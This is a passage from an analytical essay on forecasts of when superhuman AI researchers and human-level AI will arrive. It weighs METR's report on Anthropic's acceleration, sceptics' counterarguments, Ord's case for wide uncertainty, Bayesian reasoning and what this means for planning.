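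Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the report, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers. Progress comes from both better algorithms and bigger training runs, so if training runs only keep growing on trend, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Discovering better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff had reported about twelve in informal polls.

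Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI.

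| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
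| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

The dates fall within about eighteen months of each other but are far from independent, because much of the data comes from one company. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

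They separately forecast a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. This is a higher standard than Muehlhauser's median worker, but it leaves out the physical work that Grace's HLMI includes, so 2027 for this kind of AI and 2047 for HLMI could both be right.

### The case for later dates

Not everyone who took METR's report seriously accepted these dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, even though Mowshowitz had expected fast progress before the report and thought others should have too.

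Tadepalli (2026) makes the economic argument for doubt in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR ruled out computing power for training as the main cause of the acceleration, but not computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If that supply grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Six days later, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated that accounting for this puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Some of the extra computing power may be a response to better AI, but a company has to buy it, and it cannot multiply indefinitely as software can.

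Tadepalli also distrusts the speed-ups that staff report. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, algorithmic progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments. If AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 91% of its experimental computing power rather than give up its best models. OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, an older one. In the same formula, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. This leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided, and the researchers work for a different company, but the distance from 1.3 to Anthropic's 12 is very large.

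Even a superhuman AI researcher might not soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything, because other work may need data that AI can collect only slowly in the outside world. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives sceptics no reason to change their minds on this point.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long held a similar view. In 2025 his median for the full automation of remote work was about 2045. He argued that AI still lacked several basic abilities, that gaining such abilities had in the past taken enormous increases in computing power, and that those increases could not continue at the same pace for long. By late November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a discussion between him and Kokotajlo.

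Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly over the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI on a roughly fixed supply of computing power and makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20% chance of this within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

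## Arguments for and against staying widely uncertain

### Disagreement among informed people

Erdil and Kokotajlo know much of the same evidence but have very different expectations for 2027. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, treats lasting disagreement like this as a reason for wide uncertainty. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, he argues that a forecaster with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally informed people see the matter more clearly, even though an equal would do so half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

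Ord adds that even forecasters known for predicting early dates have wide distributions. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. Ord thinks a smart policymaker who had this explained to them would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen.

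Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gave the same median to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026, and said he could not rule out arrival within nine months. Both statements predate METR's report on Anthropic.

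The point about early forecasters has since weakened. By August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder was only about three years wide, though some of the narrowing comes from the switch to an easier milestone. Lifland's interval was still far wider.

The argument from disagreement depends on who counts as an equal. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied to Ord on a forum that deferring to other experts made his distribution a little wider and his median only a little later, but also raised the chance he gave to a very early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

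Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI that outdoes every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Someone who trusts them equally should average the two estimates and get at least 35%, which is still uncomfortably high.

Expert opinion has also swung back and forth. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video on why so many experts expected AI later than they had a year before. Opinion was already moving the other way when he published it. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but big swings in opposite directions within a few months suggest that many of them were too confident each time, because neither kind of news would have greatly surprised someone with a wide range.

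### Whether humility favours later dates

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that uncertainty about when AI will arrive is no reason to expect it later. He makes the argument in a dialogue about forecasts such as Moravec's and Cotra's, where a character named Humbali accuses him of overconfidence and urges him to admit his ignorance by moving his median later. Yudkowsky replies that a person who knows less about the date should spread the probability more widely, which puts more of it on very early dates as well as very late ones.

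For example, suppose two forecasters both use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Both have a median of ten years, but they differ in how sure they are.

| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Chance within 3 years | Chance of more than 50 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (fairly sure) | 0.8% | 0.1% | 11 years |
| 1.2 (very unsure) | 16% | 9% | 21 years |

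The unsure forecaster thinks AI is about twenty times as likely to arrive within three years as the confident forecaster does. The unsure forecaster's average wait is also nearly twice as long, because arrival dates can stretch far into the future but cannot fall before today. That may be why uncertainty feels like a reason to expect delay, even though both forecasters have the same median date.

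Humbali could make a better argument by naming something to fall back on, such as other people's forecasts or Davidson's base rates. Giving these some weight will move a forecaster with an early median later, and may move one with a median of 2150 earlier. Humbali would then have to defend the choice of fallback. In a comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Jacob Cannell complained that Cotra's model spread probability over several biological comparisons, most of them with little basis in engineering knowledge. Averaging several weak models also gives a wide distribution, but its centre is no better than the models.

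Whether Yudkowsky's objection applies to Muehlhauser's claim depends on what "confident" means. If it means at least 70% sure, the claim allows a median arrival date before 2043 or after 2113, so the objection does not apply. If it means at least 50% sure, the claim requires a median between those years, and ignorance alone cannot justify that.

### What measured trends leave open

Forecasters in 2026 have measurements that Muehlhauser did not have. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration that METR reported compounds. But a short run of data cannot establish whether the acceleration will compound.

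To see how much the shape matters, suppose an AI's time horizon doubles in four months. Each later doubling might take the same time, 10% less than the one before, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 months | 38 months |
| the same time | 40 months | 10 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 64 months | 55 years |

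After two doublings, the fastest and slowest of these paths are less than a month apart, and no benchmark is precise enough to distinguish them. This matters more the farther away the target is. The paths reach it about three years apart if it takes ten doublings, but half a century apart if it takes thirty. A company's private data helps less than one might hope, since METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

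In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the measured trend is also too high. He compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI and Google data on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

That 33-fold gap delays any given milestone by only about 20 months, because it amounts to about five doublings at four months each. Naam argues more convincingly that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted. A few months at one company is very little data, but if the pattern continued, the bottom row of the table would be a better guide than the top one.

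The choice of milestone adds more uncertainty. Ord suggested to Wiblin that even a superintelligent system trained in a data centre might begin work like a brilliant new graduate, with little experience of any particular job. He guessed it could need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten the wait by pooling what they learn, but none can learn from events that have not happened yet. This delay matters much more for HLMI, which covers nearly every occupation, than for a superhuman AI researcher.

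### How recent forecasts turned out

In recent years, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several later predictions, including his own, with what happened.

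| Forecast | Predicted | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
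| *AI 2027*: yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

All four predictions were too slow. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred, although its revenue figure was too low. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. Reality may be ahead of the scenario on one important measure, since Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven acceleration implied by METR's report is five months ahead.

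These results support the view that forecasters should move their dates earlier. They also support widening the ranges, because many forecasters were surprised by outcomes they had considered very unlikely. Todd's formal forecasts fit both lessons, since three of the five results fell within his stated intervals and his forecasts for the other two were much too slow.

But almost all the misses concern tests and sales. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. HLMI is defined by what machines can do in real jobs, so a forecaster whose date for mathematics was 28 years too late is not necessarily as far off about HLMI.

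### How much evidence an early date needs

Muehlhauser's 2015 forecast can serve as a starting point for working out how strong the evidence for 2027 must be. Fitting a lognormal curve to his 70% interval of 10 to 120 years, with 15% on each side, gives a median of

√(10 × 120) ≈ 35 years

and a standard deviation of about 1.2 for the logarithm. Counting from mid-2015, the curve puts 17.7% of the probability before December 2026 and another 2 percentage points between then and the start of 2028. If HLMI has not arrived by December 2026, the first part drops out, and the chance of arrival before 2028 is

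2.0 / (100 − 17.7) ≈ 2.4%.

Bayes' rule says how far evidence should move this figure:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Raising the probability that AI will arrive before 2028 from 2.4% to the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65% takes evidence that is roughly 20 to 75 times more probable if AI will arrive by then than if it will not. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. A probability of 2.4% is odds of about 1 to 40, while 35% is about 0.54 to 1 and 65% is about 1.9 to 1.

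That is a lot of evidence, but not an absurd amount for eleven eventful years. Three independent findings would be enough if each were three or four times as probable in a world where AI arrives before 2028 as in one where it doesn't. The November estimates share too much data to count as independent findings.

The example is only illustrative. A different curve through the same interval would give a different starting chance, and the AI Futures Project's milestone is not HLMI. If Muehlhauser would have given that milestone a higher chance than HLMI in 2015, less evidence is needed now.

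### Scoring Muehlhauser's claims

In 2015 Muehlhauser correctly predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. Many of the occupations in his definition involve physical work, and Erdil still expected even laundry-folding at roughly human speed to arrive only in 2027.

The prediction deserves only modest credit, because Kurzweil's followers, most surveyed experts and Hanson's respondents would all have made it too. Its success does count against the forecast of the person Muehlhauser debated in 2013, who expected AI by about 2025.

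Muehlhauser's 2013 claim is harder to score because it concerns what people were justified in believing at the time. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, that will be 14 years after the essay, well within the 30-year period about which he said nobody should be confident. But that would not show that anyone in 2013 had good reason to be confident. If the chance of arrival is the same each year and the median date is 2065, the probability of arrival within 14 years of the essay is about 17%.

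An arrival in 2027 would still favour some forecasts over others. Under a constant yearly chance r, the probability density at 14 years is

r × e^(−14r).

The most aggressive forecast that the 70% rule allows, with r at 4%, gives about twice the density of the forecast with a median of 2065, and nearly seven times that of the most conservative forecast. One event would therefore be only weak evidence for the first forecast over the second. It would be stronger evidence against the view of people who were confident in 2013 that AI was over a century away, but Muehlhauser's claim already ruled that view out.

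To refute the claim about early dates, a critic would have to show that an argument available in 2013 justified confidence. Kurzweil's extrapolation from hardware is the obvious candidate, and Aaronson's change of mind about it counts in its favour. But so many people had published dates by then that somebody was likely to be close whenever AI arrived. The critic would need to explain why a careful reader in 2013 should have picked Kurzweil's method over Hanson's, using only what was known then.

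### What a wide range means for planning

Ord thinks governments often misuse uncertainty. In the Forethought essay, he warns ministers against choosing whichever plausible date suits them and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until the events are under way. He wants governments to do much more to prepare for AI arriving early.

Ord's advice to people already working on AI safety is different. He prefers a portfolio in which different people specialise in early and late scenarios. He suspects that many of them are betting on early arrival rather than merely hedging against it, though he doesn't know how all the effort is divided. New research fields, organisations and books take years to have an effect, but some become very valuable if there is time. A book takes about five years to matter, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years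 at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

Some decisions reverse depending on when transformative AI arrives. Ord told Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

Greenblatt accepts much of this but still thinks most people should concentrate on scenarios in which AI arrives early. He argues that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, so each can make more difference. He also argues that a world resembling the present is easier to plan for, and that an early arrival is more dangerous. He expects work aimed at early scenarios to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late scenarios would be less useful if AI comes early. He is most sympathetic to the counterargument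 that much of the effort should go into improving the long-term future rather than only avoiding disaster, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He currently accepts neither claim, though he says he is very uncertain.

A simple calculation shows where the two disagree. Let p be the chance that AI arrives early. Suppose a long-term project is worth 1 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early, while a short-term project is worth k if AI comes early and s if it comes late. The short-term project is better when

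pk + (1 − p)s > 1 − p.

With Ord's p of 0.2, k must exceed 4 if the short-term project is worth nothing when AI comes late, but only 2 if it is then worth half as much as the long-term project. With p at 0.5, Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research within five years, these thresholds fall to 1 and 0.5. Two people can therefore agree that the range is wide and still divide their effort very differently, because they disagree about leverage and about how useful the short-term work would be if AI comes late.

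The formula compares individual projects, but the best use of the next person's time also depends on what everyone else is doing. If most researchers already work on early scenarios, the next researcher may do more good elsewhere, even by Greenblatt's reasoning. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 would allow or that fails if the crucial events come later. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027.
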